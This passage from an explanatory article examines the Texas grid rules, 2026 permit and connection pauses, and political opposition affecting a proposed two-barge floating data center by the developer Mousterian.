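The law also lets ERCOT direct large customers with enough backup generation to switch to it or reduce their demand in a grid emergency. Under a separate provision, customers connected at transmission voltage after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their load when it is cutting power to others. That provision has no 75 MW threshold, so it could apply to even a single barge. Diesel generators would keep the servers running, but a hyperscaler would have to plan to use them in grid emergencies as well as during local faults.

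ERCOT has also begun to study large connection requests in groups instead of one at a time, and calls the first group Batch Zero. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that the transmission plan for Batch Zero was due in fall 2027, and that applications for the next group would open in summer 2027. If Mousterian's two-barge project is not already in Batch Zero, a grid connection by mid-2028 looks very unlikely. Starting with one barge would be easier, because requests below 75 MW do not have to go through the batch process.

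### Connecting beside an existing power plant

Senate Bill 6 also makes it harder for two barges to avoid grid delays by mooring beside a power plant. ERCOT has to study the effect on the grid if a customer above the threshold wants to take power behind the meter from a plant that was already running as a stand-alone generator in September 2025. It has 120 days to complete the study once it has all the information it needs. The PUC then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or impose conditions. If the PUC does nothing, the arrangement counts as approved.

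Six months would fit Samsung Heavy's schedule if Mousterian applied in early 2027. The project could also be exempt if the plant's original registration included a large on-site customer, or if the customer's parent company owned most of the plant at the start of 2025, according to McGinnis Lochridge's *Regulatory Considerations for Large Loads Co-Locating with Natural Gas Generation*. Mousterian is too new to meet the ownership test itself, but a tenant that contracts directly for the power might.

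The conditions could be a bigger problem for the tenant than the wait. According to the law firm White & Case, a large customer beside a power plant must be able to stop drawing all power from the grid and the plant within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation. In one 2026 case, the data center developer Crusoe and its customer Ensign argued that forcing an entire site offline was disproportionate. The PUC still required the site to be able to shut down, but said ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", Utility Dive reported.

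These rules partly address the worry that the barges would take power from other Texans. If a 500 MW gas plant made all its output available to the grid before the barges arrived, it would have to do so again ahead of an expected emergency. The barges would then have to run on their own generators or shut down. But they could still push up prices on an ordinary hot evening, so the promise to ratepayers that Miller reported covers more than the law requires.

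### The two pauses of 2026

Governor Greg Abbott ordered two separate pauses. The one in August concerned connections to the grid, and the one in September concerned environmental permits.

On August 3, Abbott told the PUC and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before any of them went further. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) said that requests before ERCOT totaled over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and that about 90% came from data centers. Two barges would make up about 0.02% of that total, but the directive makes no exception for small projects. ERCOT stopped telling utilities how it had classified projects in Batch Zero, a change it announced the same day (ERCOT, 2026).

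The audit covers each project's power supply, tax breaks, owners, water use and effects on neighbors, including whether its cooling system is air-cooled, closed-loop or otherwise water-efficient. A barge's operator could report very little water consumption on board but would have to explain the barge's large water intake. In August, TechRadar said it was unclear whether regulators would treat floating facilities differently. The directive does not distinguish between data centers on land and on water.

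The second pause began on September 21, when Abbott told the TCEQ to issue no permits for data center projects until the state had finished its reviews. It applied to air and stormwater permits, and its wording was broad enough to cover a discharge permit for a barge. The agency's automated system still issued some construction permits. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that the TCEQ suspended 17 approvals and required paper applications after the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found these permits.

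Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, on November 3. Ten days later his office notified the TCEQ that ERCOT had finished collecting information, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16. The grid pause had not clearly ended by early December. ERCOT had received answers for 433 of the 465 projects it asked about and planned to publish its findings on December 10. The PUC was due to discuss them a week later.

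Giella linked the floating project's prospects to the end of the permit pause. That pause matters for the discharge permit and the generators, but the audit matters more for a barge that depends on the grid. Neither affected the Army Corps or the Coast Guard, which are federal agencies.

### What Hinojosa has proposed

Hinojosa campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data center approvals until the legislature passes stronger protections. She wants developers to show that households will not pay more for electricity or water, and she wants communities to have a say in where data centers go. Her proposals would also ban nondisclosure agreements, end subsidies and require licensed union labor. It is unclear how a union labor rule would apply to a hull built in South Korea, although it could easily cover the piles, substation and cables in Texas.

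She takes office on January 19, 2027, a week after the legislature convenes. According to Mesa, she could then replace Abbott's directives and choose who chairs the PUC and the TCEQ. Most laws passed in the spring would take effect on September 1, 2027. If she blocked new state permits until then, Mousterian would have seven months to get the remaining approvals, build the moorings and install the barge by the end of March 2028.

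Hinojosa has been more conciliatory since winning. She told CNN she does not hate data centers, only the way they take advantage of Texas. But TD Cowen analysts thought Abbott's late permits would make Democrats push her to be tougher. One of those permits was for a 750 MW gas plant to supply SpaceX's planned data center at Starbase.

A repeal of the state's sales tax exemption for large data centers looks more likely than a long moratorium, since 23 senators from both parties support repeal. At the state rate of 6.25%, the tax on each barge's $1.25 billion of servers would be about $78 million. The barges might not qualify for the exemption anyway, because it requires at least 250,000 square feet of building space, which is nearly eight full decks on a hull 100 meters long and 30 meters wide.

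### Public Citizen's objections

Adrian Shelley, Public Citizen's Texas director, dismissed the project as a gimmick and told Giella that "putting one data center in a novelty location" would not restore trust in the technology companies. His objections concern water, electricity and secrecy. Kathryn Guerra, also of Public Citizen, criticized the TCEQ for issuing permits before ERCOT had shared its audit results. The group called on the TCEQ's commissioners to resign.

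Mousterian's promises about potable water and process discharge do not cover heating of the river or effects on fish. Shelley would have good reason to ask what the operator would do in a drought. Mousterian could respond with a temperature model and a commitment to slow the computers when the river gets too warm.

The developers say they would use electricity from existing power plants. The Next Web suggested that a barge beside its own gas plant might be better placed than most projects to pass the audit. The developers' argument is less convincing now that the latest plan is to connect to the local grid. Mousterian would have to show either that the grid near its river has spare power or that it still has an agreement with a plant.

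The developers have a better answer on noise. Dallas Innovates reports that the barge should be quieter than a conventional data center in normal operation because it has no air-cooled chillers or fans. Neighbors might hardly notice it beside a gas plant. But if the barge used 3 MW diesel generators for backup, it would need about twenty. They would be loud during tests and power cuts and add to air pollution in a city that already has an ozone problem.

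Shelley called the decision not to name the river "telling" and said that such secrecy does not build trust. Developers often keep a site confidential while they negotiate for land and power, so withholding the name is not evidence of a problem, but it prevents outsiders from checking the river's flow, its protected species or the capacity of the nearby grid. Mousterian will have to name the river before it can install the barge, because the Corps and the TCEQ both give public notice of applications like these and invite comments.
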